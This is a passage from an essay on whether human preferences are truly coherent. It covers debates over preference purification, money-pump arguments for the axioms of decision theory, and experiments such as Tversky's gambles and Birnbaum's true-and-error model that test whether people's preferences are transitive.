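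Many economists respond to such inconsistencies by treating some choices as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and use that as the measure of what is good for that person. Hausman, who defends the practice, calls it preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it often assumes preferences that don't exist.

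One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who received a mug and could then sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Others, who chose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or some money, so the difference seems irrational. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better decisions, want to make people better off by their own standards. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed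 more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They ask whether SuperReasoner would ignore the display.

Infante and colleagues see no reason why SuperReasoner must choose consistently between the cake and the fruit. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but his values may not determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If they don't, he can take whichever is in front without an error of reasoning. He could also adopt a fixed preference for fruit to be consistent, but that would be a new preference, and it wouldn't show that Joe had preferred fruit all along.

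The objection also applies to more technical methods. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. They propose fitting a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removing both effects to get preferences that satisfy the axioms. Infante and colleagues question what error the patient is supposed to have made. A patient who has just read that a risk is 1 per cent doesn't believe it is some other number, even if he chooses as though he does.

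They suggest describing the method more modestly, as regularisation. An economist whose model gives every worker one home has to pick an address for people who have two, but that choice doesn't reveal where those people really live. Similarly, the doctor may need a consistent set of preferences to reach a decision, and may reasonably construct one, but she shouldn't tell the family that she has discovered what the patient wanted.

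Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to conclude that the fruit would serve him better. Hausman also suggests presenting the options without bias and asking people which they prefer.

In *'On the Econ within': a reply to Daniel Hausman* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden fill in Joe's story differently. Their Joe values his health, but also small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he wants it, and he would have regretted having to eat the fruit if he hadn't brought enough money for the cake. Asking Joe which self is the real one may not help, because his answer could also depend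 on where he is. As for unbiased conditions, neither choosing between bets nor pricing them is obviously biased, yet people rank the bets differently depending on which they do.

Both sides may be right about the version of Joe they describe. If Joe regrets his binges in every mood, even while he is eating the cake, we can reasonably infer that he would rather not have them, without assuming a rational agent hidden inside him. If his regrets change with his surroundings, we can't. In either case, the evidence is what Joe cares about and regrets. Transitivity is not part of that evidence, and Joe would be perfectly consistent if he chose cake every time.

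Hausman thinks that coherence follows from what a preference is. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he argues that a preference is a person's ranking of two options based on everything she considers relevant to their value. He agrees with Broome that such rankings must be transitive. But he doesn't think that sound reasoning always produces a ranking, and the argument of Infante and colleagues needs only that concession. Where a person has no ranking, choosing differently in different settings needn't be a mistake. Thoma (2023) notes in *Reply to Hausman* that Hausman also concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations. Idealising may be harmless when someone is choosing between a few familiar cars, but much less so when she has never decided how to weigh the options.

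### One ranking too many

A defender of purification can drop the inner agent and instead make a claim about how people ought to be. On this view, Nora's purified preferences are the ones she would have if she were coherent but otherwise as similar as possible to her actual self, and they need not already exist in her mind.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) finds this the more plausible account of purification but argues that it often fails too. She grants for the sake of argument that people ought to have complete, transitive and stable preferences, but it doesn't follow that there is one particular set they ought to have. One of her examples is a tenant who compares flats by size, commute and closeness to nature, and prefers whichever is better in more respects. The tenant ends up in a cycle, as Nora did when she compared cities in the same way. The tenant may care about all three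 features and have no view about how many minutes on a train are worth an extra bedroom. Rationality may require her to settle on a ranking, but neither the axioms nor her existing desires determine which one. Until she settles, Thoma argues, there may be no fact about which flat serves her interests best.

An observer who supplies the missing ranking is likely to be guided by their own values. Thoma suspects that this happens when advocates of nudging assume that shoppers really want the healthier snack. Supplying the ranking can also lead observers to correct people who aren't harming themselves. A tenant who changes her mind every day before signing a lease may be inconsistent, but if the delay doesn't harm her, she isn't acting against her interests.

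Thoma sees two honest ways forward. An observer can leave the ranking incomplete. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel do this by setting aside choices made when the person's reasoning was impaired, then accepting a preference only if it stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change. Or an observer can use a further standard, such as health, and admit that it doesn't come from the person. Nora's friend could pick Cardiff because it is cheap, as long as she doesn't pretend that this was Nora's judgment.

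### Can someone reasonably keep incoherent values?

The person discussed so far lacks a coherent ranking only because she has not made up her mind. Some people might think it over and decide to remain without one.

Suppose a tenant wants a tasteful flat and makes no finer distinctions of taste. Replacing one ornate golden door handle never turns a tacky flat into a tasteful one, so she is indifferent between adjacent flats in a long series where each differs from the next by one fitting. She still prefers the last flat, which is tasteful, to the first, which is tacky. Her preferences violate transitivity, because each flat is at least as good to her as the next, yet the first is worse than the last.

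She could remove the inconsistency by replacing her idea of good taste with something more exact, such as a limit of seven golden fittings. But that would change what she wants, and it is not obvious that wanting a tasteful flat was a mistake. Thoma suggests instead that she keep the vague desire and pick a cut-off when she has to choose. Her choices are then coherent, but an observer who inferred that the eighth golden fitting matters more to her than the seventh would be wrong, because the cut-off was arbitrary.

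Thoma also mentions, but sets aside, a harder kind of case in which a person's desires aren't vague and only an inconsistent ranking would capture them faithfully. If Temkin is right that different things matter in different comparisons, someone who judges carefully might have such desires. An observer would then have to either give up on consistency or call the desires themselves irrational, which means overruling what the person wants.

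There are reasonable arguments against overruling her. She may care more about each of her values than about having a tidy ranking, and any ranking might leave out something that matters to her, such as Joe's spontaneity. Infante and colleagues point out that people who know their choices depend on the setting might still want those acting for them to respect those choices.

But the friend can't decide which flight to book by respecting all of Nora's preferences, because for each city there is another she prefers. Nora has the same problem when she chooses for herself. Thoma is most persuaded by a practical argument for coherence, that people who violate the axioms can make a series of choices that leaves them certain to lose. Nora could accept this as a good reason to pick a ranking and stick to it, and still deny that the ranking reflected what she had wanted all along.

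## Do money pumps show that a person's true preferences are coherent?

An example with prices shows the loss Thoma has in mind. Suppose Nora holds a ticket to Cardiff, and a travel agent who knows her preferences form a cycle offers to swap it for one to Amsterdam if she adds £20. Amsterdam is worth the extra £20 to her, so she accepts. She then pays another £20 to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, and another £20 to swap Bangkok for Cardiff. She now has the ticket she started with and £60 less, and the agent can repeat the offers.

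Philosophers call this a money pump. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published a similar case in 1955, but in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) doubts that they were making the same point. They may have meant only that someone with cyclic preferences will regret whichever of the three options she chooses, because she prefers one of the others. Gustafsson traces the usual money-pump argument to two works from 1965.

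The argument doesn't depend on how much Nora loses or how likely she is to meet such a travel agent. She is supposedly irrational because she knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free.

### Can Nora see it coming?

As Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986, Nora can escape this pump if she knows all three offers in advance. Reasoning backwards, she sees that if she held the Bangkok ticket, she would pay to swap it for Cardiff. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with Cardiff, and she would rather keep Amsterdam. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second, and has paid £20 for a city she prefers.

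Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works on people who plan ahead like this. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) retells it with ice cream. The seller repeats any offer that the buyer refuses, so refusing the first swap no longer guarantees that she keeps what she has, and reasoning backwards leads her to accept all three swaps. But she has to assume that she would choose rationally later even after an irrational choice, and it isn't clear why she should assume this.

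Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid that assumption. In their pump, the agent makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as Nora accepts one:

1. She pays £20 and keeps her Cardiff ticket.
2. She swaps Cardiff for Bangkok, free of charge.
3. She swaps Cardiff for Amsterdam, free of charge.

If Nora reached the third offer, she would accept it, because she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. So the second offer is in effect a choice between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and she would take Bangkok. That makes the first offer a choice between Bangkok and paying £20 for Cardiff, and she prefers Cardiff even at that price. She therefore pays £20 for a ticket she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

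### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists the assumptions behind this argument. Nora must prefer each city by some margin, so that she would pay something to get it. She must reason backwards, and it must be irrational for her to knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free. The situation must be possible but needn't be likely, because he holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a person to be irrational in even one possible situation. Finally, what she ought to choose at each step must depend only on the options still open to her.

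Nora could reject the last assumption by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan even when the agent offers her Amsterdam. Gustafsson asks what she prefers at that moment. If she still prefers Amsterdam, all things considered, she chooses against her own preference by refusing it. If making the plan changed her preference, she avoids the money pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to get her to do. If she prefers to keep Cardiff because she values sticking to plans, he thinks that preference is irrational, since her reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

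Gustafsson acknowledges that the last of these replies restricts what a person can rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory, with rules only about how preferences fit together, would not do. His defence of a formal axiom therefore rests partly on a substantive judgement, which people who take pride in keeping their resolutions may reject. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on why people who don't believe in moral facts should bother with consistent ethics, is also unconvinced that keeping a commitment against one's later preferences is irrational.

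Gustafsson discusses a related objection from Thoma. Money-pump arguments depend on Nora following her preferences among the options left at each step, but the result is then criticised for going against her preferences among the options she had at the start. Thoma finds each standard plausible but thinks that neither supports the whole argument. Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for someone who satisfies the axioms, so anyone who is forced to break one of the standards is irrational. This conclusion follows only if rationality requires Nora to meet both standards.

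### From cycles to the other axioms

To give Nora a utility function, an observer needs more than the absence of cycles. Gustafsson offers similar arguments for the other axioms, including independence. Suppose a man prefers a bicycle to a scooter, but prefers a raffle for the scooter to a raffle for the bicycle with the same odds. Losers get chocolates in both. He holds a ticket for the scooter raffle. The organiser says that if he wins, she will offer him the bicycle instead, unless he pays £1 now to stop her. He knows he would accept the bicycle, so his ticket is now in effect one for the bicycle raffle, which he likes less. He therefore pays the £1, though he could have kept the scooter raffle for free by refusing the bicycle if he won.

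This argument needs no more assumptions than the one against cycles, but it rules out only a strict reversal. Someone who prefers the bicycle and is indifferent between the raffles also violates independence, and Gustafsson has to assume completeness and transitivity to show that this is irrational. He also assumes completeness in his argument for full transitivity, which covers indifference as well as strict preference. For continuity, he assumes the other three axioms and claims only to have something close to a money pump.

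Much therefore depends on completeness. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the claim, common in writing about AI safety, that theorems prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk losing out by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Money-pump arguments are, but they aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions that may be false. Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails, and that the arguments for the other axioms therefore fail too. He may be right about the full axioms, but Gustafsson's arguments against cycles and strict reversals don't use completeness.

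### Why gaps are harder to exploit

Suppose Helen can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to either. She has the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album for both, and she may accept, because she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the egg for the album, and she may accept that too. She would then have the egg again but be a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't require her to accept either swap, whereas Nora's required her to pay.

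Thornley suggests that Helen can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she won't accept the egg without it, so she keeps the album. This policy never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming.

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump doesn't force Helen to lose, and designs one that is meant to. She starts with the egg, and again the offers stop when she accepts one:

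1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the third, she therefore risks paying $1 for an album she could have had free, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to the album. So if she is cautious, she accepts the third offer. At the second offer, her choice is then between the egg at a cost of $2 and the album, and she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she therefore risks paying $2 for the egg instead of $1, with no chance of getting anything she prefers. So she pays $1 to keep an egg she already owned.

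Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. If Helen has refused the free album, she won't pay for it later, and if she has refused to pay $1 for the egg, she won't pay $2. Gustafsson objects that by the fourth offer Helen can no longer get the album for free, so paying $1 for it isn't irrational. He may be right, but Helen only needs to be allowed to refuse, and to know that she will. He argues that even this knowledge wouldn't make her earlier refusals rational, but his argument requires several further principles and the assumption that only the remaining options matter. That assumption is harder to defend here than in Nora's case, because Helen can stick to her plan without ever refusing something she prefers, while Nora has to refuse a city she prefers.

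In a different reply, the forum essay *Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of members who each have a complete ranking, and predicts that they will make agreements that fill the gaps in its preferences. Thornley objects in a comment that the essay considers only one way of making decisions, in which any member can veto a trade without looking ahead. Such an agent loses out in simple pumps, but an agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't. Even if the prediction is correct, the agreements would create a ranking that the agent didn't have before.

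### Does a cycle give Nora a reason to change?

Nora might ask why she should count the £60 she lost but ignore the improvements it bought. She paid it in three instalments, and each time she got a city she preferred to the one she had.

A more sweeping version of this challenge is that a person with incoherent preferences has no more reason to become more coherent than to become less coherent. This version treats his indifferences as transitive, which they are not. Suppose a man is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. He is willing to swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. By repeating or reversing these swaps, he can move between any two sums of money without minding any of the trades, so every sum seems to be worth the same to him. If he can put a price on everything else, then everything seems to be worth the same, including becoming more coherent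 and becoming less coherent. But he can be indifferent about every swap and still prefer $10 to $1 when he compares them directly.

Nora also prefers her Cardiff ticket and the £60 to the ticket alone. After one round of three swaps, she would probably notice that she was worse off, which would give her a reason to stop. She might not have that reason if she enjoyed the swapping itself, as a diner might happily spend a few dollars to make a waiter keep changing his pizza.

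Someone with cyclic preferences may have a reason to stop trading without having a reason to change her preferences. Carlsmith imagines someone who estimates that she will probably lose little to money pumps, and so keeps her cyclic preferences. He points out that strict money pumps seem rare in real life, and that she might gain more from practising public speaking than from making her preferences coherent.

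Another of his examples shows that cycles also cause trouble when nobody is trading. Someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One bet on a coin gives her apples for heads and pears for tails, and another gives her oranges for heads and grapes for tails. She prefers the first bet's prize however the coin lands. If the second bet's prizes were swapped, so that heads gave her grapes and tails gave her oranges, she would prefer its prize however the coin landed, even though her chance of getting each fruit would be the same as before. This reversal is a better reason to want a consistent ranking than the risk of being exploited by a travel agent.

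But Carlsmith stresses that the preferences in a cycle are a person's real preferences, and that breaking the cycle means overriding at least one of them. The person may care about each of these preferences more than about the money they would lose to a money pump.

### What does the pump reveal about earlier preferences?

Nora's friend wants to know what Nora wanted when she gave her three answers. The money pump doesn't show that she had an orderly ranking then, because it works only if her preferences really are cyclic. If she had an orderly ranking all along and one of her answers was a slip, she would have refused one of the three £20 swaps. Gustafsson's conclusion is about which preferences it is rational to have, not which ones a person already has.

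The pump also doesn't tell Nora which preference to give up. Reversing any one of the three would protect her from the travel agent's original offers:

| Preference she reverses | New favourite | What she pays |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam over Cardiff | Cardiff | Nothing |
| Bangkok over Amsterdam | Amsterdam | £20 |
| Cardiff over Bangkok | Bangkok | £40 |

The first change is the cheapest only because she started with a ticket to Cardiff. If she had started with Bangkok, making Bangkok her favourite would have been cheapest. If she ends up paying £40 for Bangkok, she gets something for her money, because Bangkok is now the city she likes best. As Carlsmith puts it, there are many coherent agents she could become. All of them would like the extra money, so it gives her no reason to become one rather than another.

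*One path to coherence*, another forum essay, argues that if an agent's own preferences determined how to resolve a cycle, there would be no cycle to resolve. This argument is too simple for a person like Nora, who has more to go on than three comparisons. She may feel less strongly about one of them, or remember that she answered it in a hurry. But then she is using her feelings and memories to decide which preference to drop, and she could have consulted them without hearing about the money pump.

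## Are human preferences transitive once noise is removed?

The money pump can't show whether one of Nora's three answers was a mistake, but evidence about other people might help. If most people whose preferences seem to form a cycle really have ordinary rankings and sometimes answer carelessly, the friend can reasonably assume the same about Nora.

The economist Robin Hanson made an argument of this kind in response to Temkin's book. *Intransitivity Is Invisible* compares moral intuitions with sightings of alien spaceships. Suppose one in a million people who look at the clouds think they see a spaceship. Even if one in a billion really saw one, nobody could learn this from the reports, because false sightings would outnumber true ones by about a thousand to one. Hanson thinks moral intuitions are also very noisy, since they vary with culture, the moment and the wording of the question.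 Noise would make some of them form a cycle even if "better than" were transitive. Because most intuitions fit a transitive ordering, he concludes that error best explains the few that don't, even if the moral truth contains some cycles.

Hanson thinks the same holds for preferences among charities, foods and films. He expects that if people estimated how often they misrank them, those estimates, corrected for overconfidence, would roughly account for the cycles in their answers. He cites no study, and a commenter asked for one.

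### How often do slips produce a cycle?

Suppose Nora really ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, but gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e, independently of the others. Her answers form a cycle if she gets only the question about Cardiff and Amsterdam wrong, or if she gets that one right and the other two wrong. The probability of a cycle is therefore

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

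which is 9 per cent if she slips one time in ten.

The friend can estimate e by asking a question twice. Nora contradicts herself when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If she slips equally often on every question, she should therefore produce cycles half as often as she contradicts herself. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice again change their answer 15 to 25 per cent of the time. If all of those changes are slips, a person with transitive preferences will show a cycle 7.5 to 12.5 per cent of the time.

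Suppose that one person in a hundred has cyclic preferences. With a 10 per cent error rate, such a person's answers form a cycle 73 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have cyclic preferences and 73 of them give cyclic answers, but so do 891 of the other 9,900, because of errors. Someone whose answers form a cycle therefore has only about an 8 per cent chance of having cyclic preferences.

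The friend can do better by asking each question five times and taking the majority answer, which is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The chance that an apparent cycle is real then rises to about 54 per cent. If real cycles are more common to begin with, the chance is higher still:

| How many people have a real cycle | Chance that an apparent cycle is real, one answer per pair | With the majority of five answers |
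|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 54% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 93% |

Hanson's argument is therefore good when people have answered each question only once and real cycles are rare. It weakens as they answer the same questions again.

Repeating a question helps only if the errors are random. The employer who ignores small differences between applicants will produce the same cycle every time, so asking him five times only makes the cycle look more convincing. Random errors also can't explain why so many people in Temkin's audiences agree about the pains and the mosquito bites, because if they are wrong, they are all making the same mistake.

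Even random errors can mislead an observer who infers a person's preference from the majority of his choices. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* describes someone choosing between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. His attitude to risk varies, and he prefers the certain $5 about 60 per cent of the time. He also sometimes picks the option he likes less, mostly when he likes the two almost equally. When he prefers the gamble, he tends to prefer it strongly, so he makes fewer errors then. As a result, he picks the gamble 53 per cent of the time.

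### Tversky's gambles

In 1969, Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on cycles. He used five gambles, each with slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. A later version in 2007 dollars runs from a 7 in 24 chance of $28 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores a difference of 1 in 24 will choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, but may choose the better odds between gambles that are far apart. Tversky tested 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they wouldn't remember their answers.

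Tversky treated the gamble a person chose more often as the one they preferred. Transitivity then requires that someone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also chooses X over Z at least half the time. Several of his participants broke this rule, which is called weak stochastic transitivity.

In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test and that only one of the violations was too large to put down to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. In 2005, Jay Myung and colleagues reanalysed the data using Bayesian statistics. Their results favoured Tversky's conclusion, but they didn't consider the possibility that his participants kept changing their minds.

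### Slips or changes of mind?

The adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place breaks Tversky's rule without making any errors, because her ranking depends on where she is teaching. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a test that allows for changes of mind. Call her three meeting places A, B and C. On any given day, someone with a transitive ranking must have either one or two of the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A, because having all three or none would be a cycle. Over many days, the probabilities must therefore satisfy

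1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This condition is called the triangle inequality. The adviser's three probabilities are each two thirds, so they add up to exactly 2 and satisfy it.

Another adviser in their example chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent, and C over A 30 per cent. He satisfies Tversky's rule and seems more consistent, but his total is 2.1. If he always chose the nearest place, A would be nearer than B on 90 per cent of days and B nearer than C on 90 per cent, so A would be nearer than C on at least 80 per cent. He chooses A over C only 70 per cent of the time, so he can't be choosing the nearest place, or following any other transitive ranking, every day.

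By this test, there is little evidence of cycles. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 datasets that each pooled many people's answers, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce. They then ran an experiment with 18 students, whom they didn't select for inconsistency. The students chose between pairs of gambles from three sets: updated versions of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and paperbacks. They saw each pair 20 times. One student broke the inequality significantly, on two of the three sets.

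### Asking twice in one sitting

The triangle inequality allows for changes of mind but not for slips. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that people can both change their minds and slip. Consider a man who always ranks A above B and B above C, but slips 10 per cent of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 30 per cent of the time on A against C. He produces the same figures as the adviser whose total is 2.1, so he fails the test although his ranking is transitive and never changes.

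Someone whose preferences are usually cyclic can also pass. Suppose that a third of the time a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another third of the time she has the opposite cycle, and the rest of the time she ranks A first, B second, and C third. The two cycles cancel out, so she chooses A over B and B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A one third of the time. These proportions satisfy both the triangle inequality and Tversky's rule.

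Birnbaum asks every question twice within a few minutes. He assumes that people don't change their minds in that time, so he treats any contradiction as a slip and uses the contradictions to estimate the error rate for each question. He calls this the true-and-error model. If someone gives the same cycle twice in one sitting, it is probably real, because a person with a transitive ranking who slips on 10 per cent of questions would do this less than 1 per cent of the time.

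He tested the method with gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed to provoke cycles. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, as in this set:

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | $15, $15 or $3 |
| Y | $10, $10 or $10 |
| Z | $27, $5 or $5 |

If someone plays the gambles separately, X has a two in three chance of paying more than Y, Y has a two in three chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a five in nine chance of paying more than X. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

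Twenty-four students compared the gambles in four such sets over 30 short sessions, and Birnbaum excluded two who seemed to answer at random. Fifteen of the other 22 gave answers consistent with transitivity, and seven had significant cycles at least some of the time. One had the same cycle in an estimated 95 per cent of cases. Another started with a mixture of patterns and then gave the same cycle every time for the last eight sessions. This student passed the triangle inequality on all four sets, so tests based only on how often people choose each option can miss cycles that are obvious in the order of the answers.

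Birnbaum estimates that cycles made up about 14 per cent of all the students' preferences in the experiment. He had earlier applied the same model to Butler and Pogrebna's data from 100 people and estimated 44 per cent for the same four sets. The rate evidently depends heavily on who takes part or how the experimenters present the gambles. Since these gambles were designed to provoke cycles, both figures are probably higher than the rate in ordinary choices.

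His results also suggest that a transitive ranking can come from a poor rule. As a check, he sometimes offered students a gamble that could never pay less than the alternative and might pay more, such as one with prizes of $10, $9 and $8 against a certain $8. Five students usually chose the worse option, apparently because they preferred a narrower range of prizes. Two of the five did so every time, and they gave the same answer to repeated questions 99 per cent of the time. Their preferences among the main gambles were transitive and nearly free of noise, but it is hard to believe that they wanted less money.

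### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, distinguish slips from preferences by how long people take to answer. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and they also make fewer mistakes, so mistakes tend to be slow. Suppose Tom picks X over Y in 12 trials out of 20, but most of his fastest answers are Y. His choices of X may then be mistakes. The method concludes that he prefers X only if

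P(he picks X within t seconds) ≥ P(he picks Y within t seconds)

for every time t, with X strictly ahead for at least one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if this condition holds, his preference for X over Y is positive on average, whatever the exact pattern of the noise. The proof assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that stronger preferences lead to faster answers.

The method can also avoid reporting a false cycle when someone changes her mind. Suppose that on two days out of three the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library because the centre is slightly nearer, and on the third day she chooses the library because it is much nearer. If she decides faster when the difference is bigger, her fastest answers favour the library, so the method draws no conclusion about that pair and doesn't report a cycle. But if she answered equally fast every day, the alumni centre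 would be ahead at every time t. One option would also be ahead at every t in each of the other two pairs, so the method would report a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day.

They applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people compared five gambles while lying in a brain scanner, and saw each pair 20 times. One of them made these choices:

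| Preferred gamble | Alternative | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 41% chance of $400 | 38% chance of $425 | 65% |
| 38% chance of $425 | 35% chance of $450 | 90% |
| 35% chance of $450 | 41% chance of $400 | 60% |

All three preferences passed the test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a real cycle. Another participant's choices also formed a cycle, with frequencies of 55, 80 and 60 per cent, but one preference failed the test, so they classify it as inconclusive.

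They then looked at every loop of gambles in which the method could identify all the preferences. On average, 19 per cent of each person's loops were cycles in the larger experiment and 14 per cent in the other. They conclude that many people really do have intransitive preferences. The most common cycles resembled the one in the table, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs and then reverse them all at once. Temkin's chains of pains and Alice's dial have the same structure.

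Some of the cycles behind these percentages may be luck, because the theorem is about true probabilities and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply it to the proportions they observed. A frequency of 60 per cent is only 12 choices out of 20, and someone tossing a coin gets at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. Counting cycles can also exaggerate how intransitive preferences are. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 options in which reversing a single preference creates 100 cycles. But the method can't classify most of the apparent cycles in either experiment, and some of those may be real too.

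The researchers who collected the brain-scanner data measured each participant's intransitivity with an index of their own. In a commentary on their paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the index wasn't based on any model of how people choose.

The research teams disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people are transitive until the data rule it out, and their test can't detect every cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer each preference separately and count the cycles that result. Birnbaum's results suggest a reasonable middle position, which is that most people are transitive most of the time, but a sizeable minority have stable cycles among gambles designed to produce cycles.

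Nora's friend should therefore start by asking her the same questions again. If the cycle disappears, it was probably a slip. If Nora repeats it in the same conversation, noise is no longer a good reason to overrule her. The cycle may still come from a shortcut she would reject if she noticed it, and none of these methods can detect that.

### Cycles that belong to nobody

Many studies combine answers from different people, which can create a cycle even when no individual's preferences contain one. *Is Complexity the Problem?* reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. 58 per cent chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, 58 per cent chose Fruit Snacks over Reese's, and 58 per cent chose Reese's over M&M's. About 4 per cent of all sets of three snacks formed a cycle like this.

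Differences in taste are enough to explain every one of them, and there is separate evidence that tastes differed. The participants had compared each snack ten times with another chocolate bar, 3 Musketeers. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. The combined cycle is no evidence that anyone lacked a transitive ranking, though this doesn't prove that each person had one.

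Pooling also affects the evidence that people rank gambles differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 323 experiments of this kind. Under its strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20 per cent of the results were significantly different from what stable preferences could produce, but this test is weak. Using choices and prices from the same people, and assuming that noise and tastes both followed a bell curve, the paper rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and when pricing in the other half.

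### What kinds of choice have researchers tested?

Most of this evidence comes from students choosing between small gambles, and some from choices of snacks and other consumer goods. Purchase data are weaker evidence about transitivity than they seem, because most GARP violations are direct contradictions between two purchases, like Tom's in January and February. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) attributes only 7.7 per cent of violations to intransitivity. With only two goods, as in Tom's case, testing for transitivity finds no violations that comparing pairs of purchases would miss.

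A few researchers have asked about more serious choices. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, 98 economics students chose between imaginary futures that differed in the risk of immediate death, the number of extra years of life, and the number of days a week with a migraine. But they saw each pair only once, so we can't tell whether a cycle in their choices was a mistake.

Asking again may not help with questions like these. Tversky could show people the same gambles 20 times because gambles are easy to forget. Someone who has just said whether she would accept a higher risk of death to be free of migraines will probably remember her answer and repeat it, so an observer would learn little from her consistency about how reliable the answer was. The same is true of deciding whether to have children or keep a promise to a dying friend. We can't learn from experiments with gambles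 how often people misjudge what they want in such cases, or how many of them have preferences that are really cyclic, and Hanson's argument depends on both numbers.

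## Do people side with the axioms when shown their own violations?

In 1952, Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage to choose between imaginary gambles, and Savage's choices violated his own theory. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives the prizes in millions of francs. In the first choice, gamble A pays 100 for certain, while gamble B has a 10 per cent chance of paying 500, an 89 per cent chance of paying 100 and a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing. In the second choice, gamble C has an 11 per cent chance of paying 100, and gamble D has a 10 per cent chance of paying 500. Savage chose A and D, as many people do.

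Each choice seems sensible. A guarantees a fortune, while D offers a prize five times as big as C's in return for a slightly smaller chance of winning. But no utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100)

and therefore that 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500). Preferring D to C means the opposite.

Savage later rewrote the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets:

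| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

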